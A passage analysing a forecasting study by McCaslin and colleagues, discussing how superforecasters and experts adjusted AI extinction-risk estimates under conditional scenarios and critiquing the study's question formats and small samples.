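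A more basic problem is that these questions measure what respondents would conclude from an event, not what they think it would cause. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links to be causal. For example, the superforecasters thought extinction would be *less* likely if there were no aligned AGI by 2070, perhaps because they took this as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind. Their answer does not imply that preventing alignment research would make the world safer.

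The third event comes closest to a combination of the two failures. It requires heavy spending on computing, agreement among experts that aligning AI is very difficult, and too little political attention to safety. It multiplied the experts' risk estimates by 4.2 on average, the largest factor in the results. That would fit the idea that technical difficulty and political neglect are much worse together than either is alone. But only five experts answered, and one person with a low starting estimate can have a large effect on an average of ratios. No question covered technical difficulty *with* good political attention, so the results can't show how much the neglect adds.

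The superforecasters reacted most strongly to a different combination, in which AI systems kill more than a million people without anyone intending it and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat. They gave this a 6% chance and said it would make extinction 23 times as likely, although one forecaster's extreme answer again accounts for much of that average. The experts weren't asked this question.

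McCaslin and colleagues also tried a format that would suit the four questions about alignment and coordination. They listed all sixteen combinations of four events happening or not happening, and asked seven superforecasters for the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction in each. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, and respondents could see the total risk their answers implied. In a simplified version with two of the events (cheap extinction-level pathogens, and mass deaths from AI with an ineffective response), the risk of extinction was 6.6 times the usual level if both happened and about half the usual level if neither did.

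With alignment and coordination in place of those events, four combinations would be enough, and the format would capture any correlation between the two. Researchers would still have to ask counterfactual questions to find out what solving one problem would achieve. The format is demanding, so McCaslin and colleagues used it only with the superforecasters. It may also change people's estimates. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall risk estimates since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause could be events in the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios.
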